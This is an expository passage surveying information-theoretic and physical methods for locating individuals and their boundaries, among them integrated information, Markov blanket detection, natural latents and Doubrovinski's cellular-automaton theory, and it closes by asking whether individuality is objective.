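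Doubrovinski uses size differently, in a theory of how regions persist and divide in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow a simple rule. A later region can continue an earlier one only if an experimenter examining the later region could recover most changes made to the earlier one. Among the regions that pass, he keeps those of nearly minimal size. Their parts must also be connected by influences, and a short program must be able to locate them. Huge regions would qualify without the size limit, and regions assembled from pieces of separate copies would qualify without the connectedness condition. Two independent bits fail this condition, so they do not merge. However, the procedure considers every starting region and returns a nested structure instead of one best boundary.

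### The weakest division

Integrated information scores a system by how badly it would suffer from being cut in two. For each way of dividing the system into parts M₁ and M₂, the investigator calculates how much information is lost when the interactions between the parts are removed. The *integrated information*, Φ, is the loss at the division where the loss is smallest, which is the *minimum information partition*. In one version, *stochastic interaction*, the loss is

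H(M₁′ | M₁) + H(M₂′ | M₂) − H(X′ | X)

where X is the whole system and a prime marks the next state. The first two terms give the uncertainty that remains when each part is predicted only from itself, and the last gives the uncertainty that remains when the whole is predicted from the whole.

*Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2017) compares this version with two others. One is the mutual information between the parts, taking each part's present and next states together. The other, *geometric* integrated information, removes only each part's influence on the other's next state and keeps any correlation between the parts at the same moment. The table applies all three to pairs of bits, which can be divided in only one way. Values are in bits.

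| Pair of bits | Mutual information | Stochastic interaction | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and neither ever changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, and they swap values at every step | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Always equal, and neither ever changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both copy the same hidden coin, tossed afresh at every step | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Any number of independent permanent bits together score 0, so the whole no longer automatically has the highest score. Suppose the world consists of two separate pairs of swapping bits. Each pair has a stochastic interaction of 2 bits, but the four bits together score 0 because a cut between the pairs loses no information. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* makes the same argument with two independent couples and calls such a cut the informational "weakest link".

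The last two rows show that the versions use different criteria for what binds a system together. Mutual information would treat two towns shaken by the same earthquakes as one system, while the geometric version would not. But if one town's tremor is recorded one step after the other's, as in the earlier example of a false flow, the geometric version also gives 1 bit.

To find individuals, an investigator must compare the scores of different subsets. *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness* defines a *complex* as a subset whose weakest division is stronger than the weakest division of every larger set containing it. The swapping pairs meet this definition.

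Size also distorts the search. A small part has little information to lose, so the weakest division often cuts off a single variable. Suppose that cutting off one variable with 1 bit of entropy loses 0.9 bits, while splitting the system into halves with 10 bits of entropy each loses 2 bits. The first division is weaker, but dividing each loss by the entropy of the smaller part gives 0.9 and 0.2, which makes the split into halves weaker. An earlier version of integrated information theory used this correction. Kitazono and colleagues note that it does not suit continuous variables, whose entropy can be negative, and *Measuring Integrated Information* warns that such corrections make the result unstable under small changes. That paper's comparison of measures avoids the problem by allowing only divisions into equal halves, which would be too restrictive for finding an individual of unknown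 size.

### How long the search takes

The number of candidates depends on what the investigator is searching for. The table gives the number for 20 variables.

| Object of the search | Number of candidates |
|---|---|
| A division into system and environment (2ⁿ − 2) | 1,048,574 |
| The weakest cut of one system into two parts (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) | 524,287 |
| The weakest cut of every possible subsystem | 1.7 billion |
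| A division into any number of parts | 52 trillion |

A computer can check a million divisions, but each added variable doubles the number to check. Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, estimated that an exhaustive search for the division that loses the least information would take about 123 days for 40 variables. Their method took one second. It found the correct division in every case small enough to check, and it handled 1,000 variables in under three hours.

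The fast method works because mutual information between two parts is both symmetric and *submodular*. Submodular means that adding a variable to a small set raises the loss at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. An algorithm by Maurice Queyranne finds the exact minimum of any function with both properties, and the number of evaluations grows with the cube of the number of variables.

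In each round, the algorithm finds two variables for which the lowest-value cut separating them is the one that isolates the second from all the others. It records that cut, merges the two variables into one and starts again. The lowest-value cut overall either separates the pair, in which case the recorded cut is just as good, or keeps the pair together, in which case it can still be found after the merger. After n − 1 rounds, the lowest-value cut recorded is the answer.

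A\* with a size penalty has no such guarantee, because a variable can add more to a larger set than to a smaller one. For two swapping bits, A\* is 0 for each bit alone and 2 for the pair. A search that adds one variable at a time can fail on this example. With a penalty of 0.9 per variable, the pair scores 0.2 but each bit alone scores −0.9, so the search stops before adding either bit. Searches for Markov blankets face a similar problem when variables are informative only in combination. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) modifies a standard one-at-a-time method to test whole sets of variables. The modified method provably finds the right blanket, under assumptions that include a limit on how many variables must be considered together. With 100 variables, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to test.

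Kitazono and colleagues tested Queyranne's algorithm on stochastic interaction and geometric integrated information, although neither measure is submodular. In simulated systems of 14 variables, the algorithm found the weakest cut in every trial for stochastic interaction. For geometric integrated information, it found the weakest cut in all trials with randomly connected systems and in 97% of trials with systems made of two unconnected halves. It also succeeded in all 100 tests on recordings from sets of 14 electrodes in a monkey's brain.

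The algorithm's few failures matter more for finding boundaries than for measuring integration. The cuts it returned had the second or third lowest loss out of thousands, so the estimate of Φ was almost right. But the boundary was badly wrong, because the algorithm isolated a single variable when the true cut ran between the two halves.

*Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) argues that a complex biological system is unlikely to divide into one node and everything else. It recommends spectral clustering, which groups variables by their correlations and tends to produce parts of similar size. The method is reasonable for brain networks but would be poor at finding a small parasite in a large host. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, avoid the search by studying infinitely large systems whose units are all alike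 within each region. This lets them derive the weakest cut, which isolates a single unit, but few real systems are so uniform.

All these shortcuts find the weakest cut of a given system. Finding the complex requires a further search over subsystems, as Kitazono and colleagues point out.

### The best of many noisy scores

Scores estimated from data contain random errors, so the highest estimate among many candidates is likely to be too high. Suppose an investigator records 1,000 bits, each set by a fresh coin toss at every step, and collects 100 pairs of successive values for each bit. The true A\* is 0 for every bit. The bias of the plug-in estimator raises the average estimate to 0.005 nats, but the highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 0.06 nats, twelve times the average.

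Selection causes this kind of error even when each estimate is right on average. If m candidates are equally good and their estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high by at most σ√(2 ln m) on average. This limit is 3.7σ for 1,000 candidates and 5.3σ for a million, and it holds even if the errors are correlated, as they will be when candidates share most of their variables. Integrated information is measured across the weakest division, which is found by taking the lowest of many noisy values, so selection makes the estimate too low. A search for the complex then takes the highest of these low estimates, so the direction of the final error is hard to predict.

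Rescoring the winner on held-out data, set aside before the search, can correct its score. In the example, 100 new pairs for the winning bit would again give an estimate of about 0.005 nats. This removes the selection error but not the ordinary estimation bias. The held-out data must be independent of the data used in the search, so holding out whole runs is safer than holding out alternate moments of one run. If the investigator uses the held-out data to choose another winner, scoring that winner requires fresh data.

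Held-out data can't show whether the search missed a better candidate, whether the time step was badly chosen, or whether a hidden common cause affects both sets of data. Repeating the whole search on different parts of the data is also useful. If the winning scores agree but the boundaries differ, the investigator has measured a degree of individuality but hasn't established where the individual's boundary lies.

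Rajpal and colleagues could not have tested every possible group, since 1,024 species form about 1.6 quadrillion groups of six. They sampled groups, starting with the most populous species, and averaged the scores for each size. Averaging avoids most of the selection error because it leaves only 15 sizes to choose between. The result is a typical size for a cohesive group, but it doesn't identify which species form one.

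### Searching for blankets that move

Matter flows through a flame or a living cell, so the particles that make up its boundary keep changing. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, present an algorithm for finding such boundaries. They acknowledge that having a Markov blanket is too weak a condition to define an object, because every element of a system has one at every moment. They therefore look for the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system changes.

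The algorithm assumes that a few hidden variables summarise the environment (s), the boundary (b) and the inside of the object (z), and that they change as follows:

s′ = A₁s + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃s + A₄b + A₅z + noise

z′ = A₆b + A₇z + noise

Each A here is a matrix of coefficients, unrelated to the colonial measure. The environment and the inside never appear in each other's equations, so they can interact only through the boundary. Every measured element, such as a particle or a point on a fuse, is labelled as environment, boundary or inside at each moment. Its measurements depend only on the hidden variables for its current label. Labels can change, but an element can't pass from environment to inside without first belonging to the boundary.

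The algorithm repeatedly estimates the labels from its current estimates of the hidden variables, re-estimates the hidden variables from those labels, and then updates the coefficients. Its objective, a lower bound on the log-probability of the data under the model, penalises unnecessary complexity. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times for each system and kept the result with the highest bound.

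The blanket is therefore an assumption of the model, not a finding. The algorithm looks for the labels that give the best fit for a model in which the inside and outside are independent given the boundary. It does not test whether this independence holds, and would return such labels even for a system where it does not.

Beck and Ramstead tested it on four simulated systems:

- **Newton's cradle**, a row of five hanging balls that pass on momentum by colliding. In the most common solution, the moving balls were the object and the stationary ones the environment, with a boundary that existed only briefly around collisions. In the next most common, the stationary balls were the boundary, and the moving balls were the object on one side and the environment on the other.
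- **A burning fuse.** The label for the object followed the flame along the fuse and vanished when the flame went out. Some runs instead labelled the burned part as the object, but these had lower bounds.
- **The Lorenz attractor**, a point that circles chaotically around two centres. The point was "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between.
- **Particle Lenia**, a simulation in which particles form a cell-like cluster. The algorithm used five object labels, including separate ones for an early and a later form of the membrane.

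The fuse is the most convincing case, because critics had cited flames as things that blankets could not describe. A method with fixed labels could not have followed the flame. The cradle is more troubling, because its two solutions put the boundary in different places. Beck and Ramstead observe that people also see it either as a single pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls, so both solutions are sensible. For the Lorenz attractor, the labels divide the history of one point into phases, and "object" and "environment" could be swapped without changing anything.

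Beck and Ramstead judged the results mainly by whether they looked sensible. They trained the algorithm on all the data, so they had no held-out data on which to test the chosen boundaries. They say this version can't be relied on for prediction. Its linear equations treat everything nonlinear as noise, and without new data its labels soon become equally uncertain everywhere.

Before the search begins, the investigator also chooses what to measure, the maximum number of objects, the number of hidden variables for each object and the number of *roles*, or different patterns of measurement that one label can cover. The simplicity penalty can leave some of this capacity unused. In the Particle Lenia test, Beck and Ramstead allowed eleven objects and the algorithm used five. But the algorithm cannot exceed the maximum. What counts as simple also depends on the kind of equations allowed.

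Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, uses this dependence in product design. He extends the algorithm by adding penalties for boundaries that don't meet a designer's requirements, such as those for a cup. When the data fit several kinds of boundary, the requirements determine which one is chosen, and when the data contain no information, the requirements alone determine the result. This is the method's purpose in design, but it would be a problem for a biologist with weak data, because any strong prior assumption would influence the result in the same way and the algorithm would still return a boundary.

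## Can a boundary measure be made independent of the observer?

A designer may want a cup's boundary to depend on what the cup is for, but a biologist wants investigators with different habits to find the same organism. But no measure is independent of every choice. A measure is *invariant* if it keeps its value under a particular class of redescriptions, which are different ways of recording the same world. For example, A\* keeps its value when an investigator relabels the system's states, but not when the new variables mix the system with its environment. Anyone who proposes an observer-independent measure therefore has to say which redescriptions it allows, and who or what determines them.

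Klajn and Smolić (2013), in *Subtleties of invariance, covariance and observer independence*, warn physicists not to confuse invariance with independence from the observer. A train's speed relative to one cyclist is the same however a mapmaker draws the axes, but a faster cyclist would measure a different speed. Similarly, A\* is invariant under relabelling but still depends on the probabilities and time step that an observer supplies.

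Allowing every redescription would leave nothing to measure. Suppose a world cycles through four equally likely states in a fixed order. One investigator describes it with two bits that count from 0 to 3 in binary. The low bit switches at every step, so its A\* is 1 bit. Another investigator uses bits a and b, where the next a is the opposite of b and the next b is the present a. This describes the same cycle, but A\* is 0 for both a and b. A measure that allowed every renaming of the four states would have to give the same result for both descriptions. It could depend only on the fact that the four states form a cycle, which does not divide the world into parts.

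*Are observers reducible to structures?* (Stoica, 2023) makes a similar argument about physics. Physical laws express only relations, and any structure that is possible in one parametrisation of the state space is also possible in another. If observers were only such structures, observers in different parametrisations would perceive the same system in different states. Some restriction on redescriptions is therefore necessary. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) accepts this, and calls a feature objective if it is stable across the "admissible representations" for a given range of observations. This definition still requires a justification for which representations count as admissible.

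No theory of individuality seems to use the phrase "observer-invariant variables". The closest proposal is probably Barnett and Seth's *Dynamical independence* (2023), which looks for large-scale variables, such as totals or averages, that behave like dynamical systems in their own right. Such a variable is dynamically independent if the small-scale details do not help predict its future once its own past is known. The measure is the transfer entropy from the small-scale process to the large-scale variable, which is like nC with the whole world in place of the environment.

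If the candidates include every function of the world's state, a one-to-one change of small-scale variables does not affect their scores. For example, the low bit of the counter is a XOR b in the other description, and it is dynamically independent in both. However, a freshly tossed coin that nothing affects is also dynamically independent, as are two permanent bits x and y, and x XOR y. Observers who use this measure would agree on the scores but would still need another reason to call one of these variables an individual.

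### Variables that observers must share

Two observers can make the same predictions while using different concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one observer can be sure that another's model contains the same concept. They consider two observers whose models assign the same probabilities to two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model also has a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that explains why X₁ and X₂ are related. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

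mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ share no further information once Λ is known, the same condition as screening by a Markov blanket. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable region gives a good estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region gives almost no further information about a distant one.

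Their central theorem is that a latent variable that meets the first condition determines every variable that meets the second. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a comment on their work, gives a short proof using standard properties of information. For any variables Λ and Λ′,

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, every term on the right is 0, so Λ determines Λ′.

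Suppose one observer, Alice, uses a natural latent, and another, Bob, uses any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Then Bob's latent determines Alice's, so her concept is guaranteed to be translatable into his model. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in their labels. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice's latent must be redundant if the guarantee is to cover every latent Bob might choose. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, or he could use X₂, so Alice's latent must be computable from each of them. *minimal motivation of natural latents* extends the result to latents that are computable from one another only with some added noise.

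The inequality also covers approximate cases. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias mediates between the two batches. The median result of the first batch, heads or tails, is almost redundant, because someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. Under their general bound, anyone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, and the inequality above lowers this limit to 0.058 bits.

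To apply this to individuality, let X₁ be the state of the whole world now and X₂ its state at the next step. The table gives the exact natural latent for four worlds from earlier examples.

| World | A\* of the whole world, in bits | Natural latent between present and next state |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent bit x and one random bit y | 1 | x |
| Two permanent bits x and y | 2 | The pair (x, y) |
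| One bit that flips one time in ten | 0.531 | None |
| One coin tossed afresh at every step | 0 | Only a constant |

The first row improves on A\*, which missed the permanent bit when an investigator used u = x XOR y and v = y. The natural latent is still x with these variables, because the theorem holds under any one-to-one relabelling of the whole present state and of the whole next state, including those that mix parts of the world.

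In the second row, observers must agree on the two permanent bits taken together, but the theorem does not favour describing them as x and y over describing them as x and x XOR y. Natural latents can therefore identify what persists but may not identify how it divides into individuals.

The flipping bit has no exact natural latent because every combination of present and next values occurs. Only a constant can be read with certainty from each value alone, and a constant does not explain why the two are related. The bit's present value is an approximate natural latent, with an error of 0.469 bits. If the bit flips only one time in a thousand, the error is 0.011 bits. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example, in which part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same for a long time while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The conserved part should then be an approximate natural latent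 between the earlier state and the later one. This is close to the persistence that Krakauer and colleagues look for, and it is a reason for different observers to notice the same persistent things.

Natural latents are of limited use for drawing boundaries because they have a value but no location. In an earlier example, an inside bit and an outside bit each copied a boundary bit's previous value. That previous value is a natural latent between the inside and the outside, but the inside and outside bits are equally good natural latents because they always match it. Observers must agree about the value but may still disagree about which of the three bits is the boundary.

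The guarantee also assumes that the observers already agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and on how to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about anything else. These assumptions are reasonable for two scientists with the same instruments and plenty of data, but less reasonable for the visitors to an exoplanet whom Krakauer and colleagues imagine, whose main problem is choosing what to measure and how to divide it.

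### The scale with the most integrated information

Integrated information theory includes a rule for choosing the scale. The investigator calculates integrated information, Φ, for different sets of elements at different levels of detail, and takes the scale with the highest Φ as the system's own. According to the theory, this scale is a property of the system's causal structure, not a convenience for the investigator.

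*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rule with a simulated agent that catches falling blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoids those of sizes 4 and 5. It is correct 97.7% of the time. At the coarse level, its "brain" has two sensors, three hidden elements that all affect one another, and two motors. At the fine level it has 72 elements, nearly all of them simple logic gates. Each hidden element and each motor corresponds to a "black box" of 10 to 17 gates, and the coarse description includes only the state of the box's output gate at every fourth step. The agent behaves identically at both levels, but its Φ is higher at the coarse level. This is probably because most connections within a black box run in one direction, so cutting one removes little mutual influence. The coarse description omits those connections and keeps the loops between the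 hidden elements.

This result shows that the most detailed description need not have the highest Φ. It is weaker evidence that the rule alone would identify the right scale, because Albantakis and colleagues built the black boxes into the agent and compared their designed level with the level of the gates. There are more than 10⁷⁰ ways to group 72 elements, and an investigator must also choose how many fine steps make up one coarse step and how each group's state depends on its members.

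The calculation also needs a probability model. Albantakis and colleagues treat all previous states of the system as equally probable and hold everything outside the system fixed in its current state. They reject observed frequencies because these are available only to an outside observer, not to the system. As with effective information, the uniform distribution makes the result depend on the observer's list of states. In a provisional comparison of theories, Doubrovinski describes integrated information as only partly invariant because it depends on the choice of elements and the level of detail.

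Picking the single best scale could also discard real structure at other scales. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026) gives the example of a computer, which people can describe by its circuits, its machine code or its operating system. Its theory identifies every scale that makes an irreducible contribution to how a system works, and measures how widely those contributions are spread. For organisms made of cells, this seems more natural than choosing only one scale.

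Another option is to use a coarse description that the system itself produces. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Structural Self-Organization via Internal Coarse-Graining and Downward Causation*, consider systems that compress their detailed states into a few broad variables, which then constrain how those states change. Some bacteria come close to this when they release a signalling molecule and change their behaviour once its concentration is high enough. The concentration summarises the population, and the bacteria themselves respond to it, so a biologist has a reason to prefer it to other summaries. The biologist still has to choose what to record to discover it.

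### The boundary that uses information most efficiently

Physical quantities such as energy might provide a more neutral standard, because they do not depend on how anyone names a system's states. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proposes to identify an agent by choosing the boundary that makes it most efficient. The theory builds on Landauer's principle that erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature.

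Fagan defines two efficiencies:

χ = W / I_irr

κ = W / I_rev

Here W is the work the agent causes in its surroundings, I_irr is the information it irreversibly erases, and I_rev is the information it processes without losing any distinctions. He calls χ "intelligence" and κ "consciousness", but stresses that κ is a physical ratio and has nothing to do with experience. To calculate W, he subtracts what would have happened if the agent's boundary had been passive, so an avalanche that the agent watched but did not start doesn't count towards W.

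The boundary consists of the variables through which the agent and its environment affect each other. Fagan selects it together with an internal *encoding*, a coarse description of the agent's states. The environment may affect the inside only through the boundary, and the encoding must preserve the distinctions the agent needs for prediction and control. Neither the boundary nor the encoding should include unnecessary detail. The best description of the agent then maximises χ and κ together.

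One problem is that the two maxima may occur at different boundaries. Suppose two candidate boundaries both give W = 20 joules. The first has 2 nats of erased information and 10 nats of preserved information, while the second has 5 nats erased and 4 preserved.

| Candidate | χ, in joules per nat | κ, in joules per nat |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 5 |

Neither boundary is best on both measures, so someone has to decide how much weight each deserves.

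The boundary with the highest efficiency can also enclose the wrong object. Suppose an engineer presses a switch to demolish a building. If the boundary surrounds the engineer, the agent erases a great deal of information in causing the demolition. Shrinking the boundary to surround only the switch reduces the erasure to about one bit for the same demolition, so χ is much higher. The requirement to preserve useful distinctions does not clearly exclude the switch, because it reliably keeps the one distinction required for its function.

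The value of χ can also depend on the choice of encoding. Fagan points out that a coarser encoding never shows more irreversibility than a finer one, so a coarser description can reduce I_irr and raise χ. He expects excessive coarsening to reduce the work as well, because the agent would lose distinctions it needs. That is true when an engineer builds a simpler machine, but not when a biologist describes a bacterium more crudely, because the bacterium still does the same work.

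Fagan acknowledges much of this dependence. He calls his measures "scale- and boundary-relative" and the identification of an agent a "fundamental modelling decision". The version of χ that counts only useful work also requires someone outside the system to specify a goal. The theory provides a common physical measure for comparing boundaries, but the comparison still depends on the observer.

### Individuals in a grid of cells

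Doubrovinski starts from a cellular automaton whose rule is completely known. The automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to the states of nearby cells. He replaces entropy with algorithmic information, which is defined without probabilities. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x | y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x when given y. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

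A *lineage* is a sequence of regions, one for each time step, that meets two conditions. The first is *continuity*, which requires that each region's contents, plus at most k extra bits, determine the next region's contents, and vice versa. The contents can still change completely over many steps, as when people replace a ship plank by plank. The second is *transmission*, which Doubrovinski tests by experiment. The experimenter replaces the contents of an earlier region, runs the rule forward and examines a later region. The earlier region transmits to the later one if, for at least three quarters of all possible replacements, the experimenter can work out the replacement from the later region's contents and at most k extra bits. A program of at most k bits must also be able to locate the later region.

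Two regions are *separated* if, for at least three quarters of the replacements, the later region contains at most k bits of information about what the experimenter put into the earlier one. Transmission and separation cannot both occur for regions that hold more than about 2k bits. Lineages belong to the same individual if changes can pass between them, directly or through other lineages. An individual has split into two when changes can no longer pass between two groups of its lineages.

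Continuity alone is not enough to locate an individual. If a pattern is simple, a short program can reproduce its whole history, so even a sequence of empty regions drifting across the grid meets the condition. A continuous sequence can lose the information in a random pattern only gradually. For a pattern of 100 random bits and k = 5, it needs at least about 20 steps to reach empty space.

Experiments are also needed to tell exact copies apart. Because their contents are identical, a short program can produce either copy from the other, and no measure of those contents shows whether there are two individuals or one. But if changing one copy affects its own future and not the other's, they are separate.

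Doubrovinski proves that a record of what happened cannot by itself settle whether two patterns are separate individuals. In his example, every cell holds two bits, and the grid contains two copies of a pattern written in the first bits. All the second bits are 0. Under one rule, nothing ever changes. Under the other, the first bits stay where they are and the second bits move one cell to the right at every step. Since the second bits are all 0, both rules produce the same history. But if an experimenter writes a message into the second bits of the left-hand copy, it eventually reaches the right-hand copy only under the second rule. The copies are separate individuals under the first rule but not under the second. Any measure that uses only the history, including A\*, therefore gives the same result for both rules.

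The experimenter also has to measure how much information from each change is carried along, not only which changes have an effect. In a second pair of systems, a pattern moves to the right, and each cell can hold several bits. One rule carries all the bits along, while the other keeps only whether the number of 1s in each cell is odd or even. Both rules carry the actual pattern along unchanged, so the histories are identical. Experimental changes also have effects in the same places under both rules. But the first rule preserves the whole of each change and the second preserves only one bit per cell, so the moving pattern is a lineage only under the first.

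### One pattern becomes four

Doubrovinski applies the theory to the parity rule, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose only one cell starts as 1. After one step, its four neighbours are 1. On the second step, the diagonal cells each have two neighbours that are 1 and the original cell has four, so these are all set to 0. The only 1s left are two cells away from the start, one in each direction. The same cancellation happens at every power of two, so the 1s are four cells away after four steps and eight cells away after eight.

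Because the rule adds up the effects of separate cells, any larger pattern behaves in the same way. Doubrovinski proves that a pattern in a square of side q becomes four separate individuals by step q at the latest. They travel up, down, left and right, and hold exact copies of the original at every step that is a power of two, from q onwards. Between those steps, each still contains enough information to reconstruct the original. The split persists over a range of k values spanning about q² bits, the capacity of the original square. He treats this range as a measure of how robust the individuals are.

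This theorem starts from the four moving squares. A second theorem shows that at large powers of two, every region that qualifies as a descendant overlaps exactly one of these squares. For patterns of side 4, a computer search at twelve times looked for squares of the same size that determine the original. It found exactly four at nine of these times, one in each direction, but sixteen at steps 12 and 20, because the grid then contains four displaced copies of an earlier stage. Doubrovinski conjectures that the complete family tree still contains four individuals throughout, but has not proved it.

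The parity rule copies every pattern, so the theory doesn't show that the original pattern was a special object. Doubrovinski defines a further property, *autonomy*, which resembles a Markov blanket. A region is autonomous if changes inside it reach a later region in full while changes in a surrounding collar contribute almost nothing. He proves that under the parity rule, autonomy depends only on the shapes of the regions and the time between them, so it cannot distinguish one pattern from another. For a square of side 4 with a collar one cell wide, the collar contributes nothing to the right-hand copy after 8, 16, 24 or 32 steps, but up to 12 bits at other times. A rule with self-repairing membranes might contain preferred individuals, but finding one for which this can be proved is an open problem.

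According to the paper's declaration, Doubrovinski proposed the approach and directed the revisions, while the AI model Claude formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text.

### The price of invariance

Doubrovinski's theory allows an observer to rename the cells in any computable way, and to rename the non-empty states within each cell, provided that the rule changes to match. The definitions use no distances between cells, so even scrambling the grid's layout makes no difference. Transmission, separation and lineages are all preserved, although the threshold k may shift by a constant. The requirement that descendants be of nearly minimal size may not be, because a small shift in k can change the minimum.

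These constants are unavoidable in algorithmic information, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. They matter little for large objects but can exceed the information in small ones. If the constants in the theorem about the four individuals were each 1,000 bits, the theorem would cover no thresholds for a square of side 10, which holds only 100 bits. For a square of side 100, it would cover thresholds from 1,000 to 9,000 bits. The theory is therefore of little use for the one-bit systems on which A\* is easiest to understand.

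Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning no program can find its exact value for every object. Compressing a file gives an upper limit, but a shorter description may always exist. Doubrovinski reduces this problem by proving that separation and the experimental part of transmission are nearly equivalent to counting how many replacements lead to the same result. An experimenter could in principle count all 65,536 replacements for a square of side 4, but a square of side 10 has about 10³⁰. Measuring continuity and the information needed to locate a region still requires Kolmogorov complexity.

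The counting also reintroduces something like a probability model, because requiring success for three quarters of all replacements gives each of them equal weight. Doubrovinski shows that the test is closely related to Ay and Polani's information flow with uniform interventions. His test removes the distribution over histories and environments, but it still requires a way to weight possible changes against one another. Algorithmic information does not guarantee independence from the observer either. *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) uses it to define emergence relative to an agent, which discovers a short and accurate large-scale model that it could not have derived from the small-scale rules.

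The main limitation is that someone must supply the cells and the permitted experiments. Doubrovinski's invariance does not cover redescriptions that merge several cells into one, or arbitrary renamings of the whole grid's state. He argues that no theory of this kind could cover such renamings, because a history open to all of them has no parts, and two copies would be indistinguishable from one. In the world of two permanent bits, his theory also gives no reason to choose x and y as the cells rather than x and x XOR y. Doubrovinski says that information does not determine which states an experimenter can set independently, so the description of the system has to specify them. Whoever designs a cellular automaton specifies these states along with the rule, but a biologist studying a colony has to work them out.

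## Is individuality objective?

No known method of measuring individuality removes every choice, and the evidence that scores are relative to stated choices is overwhelming. It does not follow that the choices are arbitrary or that there is no fact about which individuals exist.

Velocity, for example, is objective even though it depends on the frame of reference. A car may travel at 100 km/h relative to the road and 30 km/h relative to a lorry in front of it. Both figures are correct, and it would be wrong to say that the car is travelling at 60 km/h relative to the road. The purpose of the measurement can determine which frame to use. A police officer enforcing a speed limit needs the car's speed relative to the road, while an engineer estimating how badly the car could damage the lorry needs its speed relative to the lorry.

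Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, adopts a distinction between two senses of objectivity from Denbigh and Denbigh. A result is objective in the weaker sense if observers agree on it, and in the stronger sense if it does not depend on human cognition. Biologists who make the same choices will calculate the same A\*, so A\* easily meets the weaker standard once they state their choices. The dispute about individuality is mostly about the stronger sense.

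### How far the comparison with velocity goes

Physics has laws for converting measurements between frames. If the car moves at speed v along the road and the lorry at speed V in the same direction, the car's speed relative to the lorry is v − V. Two observers who know how their frames move relative to each other can convert each other's results without measuring the car again.

For boundary measures, conversions are this easy only for superficial choices. Most other conversions require the complete probabilities of present and next states, and some cannot be reversed.

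| Change of description | What an investigator needs to convert A\* | Is the change reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to nats | The score, multiplied by 0.693 | Yes |
| New names for the system's states | The score, which stays the same | Yes |
| One-to-one change of variables that mixes system and environment | The complete probabilities | Yes |
| Different distribution over present states | The complete probabilities and the new distribution | Yes, if every state keeps some probability |
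| Fewer, broader states | The complete probabilities | No |
| Longer time step | The complete probabilities | Not in general |

No formula can calculate the score of x XOR y from the scores of x and y alone. When the two bits each flip one time in ten, their own scores are the same whether they flip independently or together, but the score of x XOR y differs between the two cases.

At everyday speeds, observers in different frames also agree on the difference between two velocities. The car is 30 km/h faster than the lorry in any frame that moves steadily along the road. The difference between two A\* values can change with the conventions chosen, and even their ranking can reverse, as it did for the flipping bit and the noisy readings when the time step grew. Debs and Redhead argue in *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention* that physics can represent the world objectively although it depends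 on convention. That defence is harder to make for A\*, because so little about it stays the same when the conventions change.

### Are the choices arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues apply the language of reference frames to agency and go further than relativity. On the definition they adopt, an agent is an individual with a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that judging each of these four conditions requires an arbitrary commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

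For individuality, they cite Jiang's result that an agent's best policy can depend on its boundary, and the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick that may or may not count as part of the person holding it. For the source of action, they rely on work by Kenton and colleagues, in which the answer depends on the choice of variables. Goals are too easy to find, because any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero, and even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have exactly that as its goal. Whether a system is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

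These examples make a good case for relativity, though Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they neither rigorously define a frame nor give a formal proof. The case for arbitrariness is weaker. In Bohr's example, the status of the stick depends on what the person is doing, which the observer does not decide. Abel and colleagues also allow that individuality may differ from the other conditions, because drawing a boundary partly means choosing which system to ask about. Two people can get different totals for the residents of Paris without disagreeing if one includes the suburbs and the other does not.

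Abel and colleagues could reply that someone must still decide which activities matter. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that the choice might be based on predictive or explanatory power. If that principle is sound, some frames are better than others, so the choice is not arbitrary.

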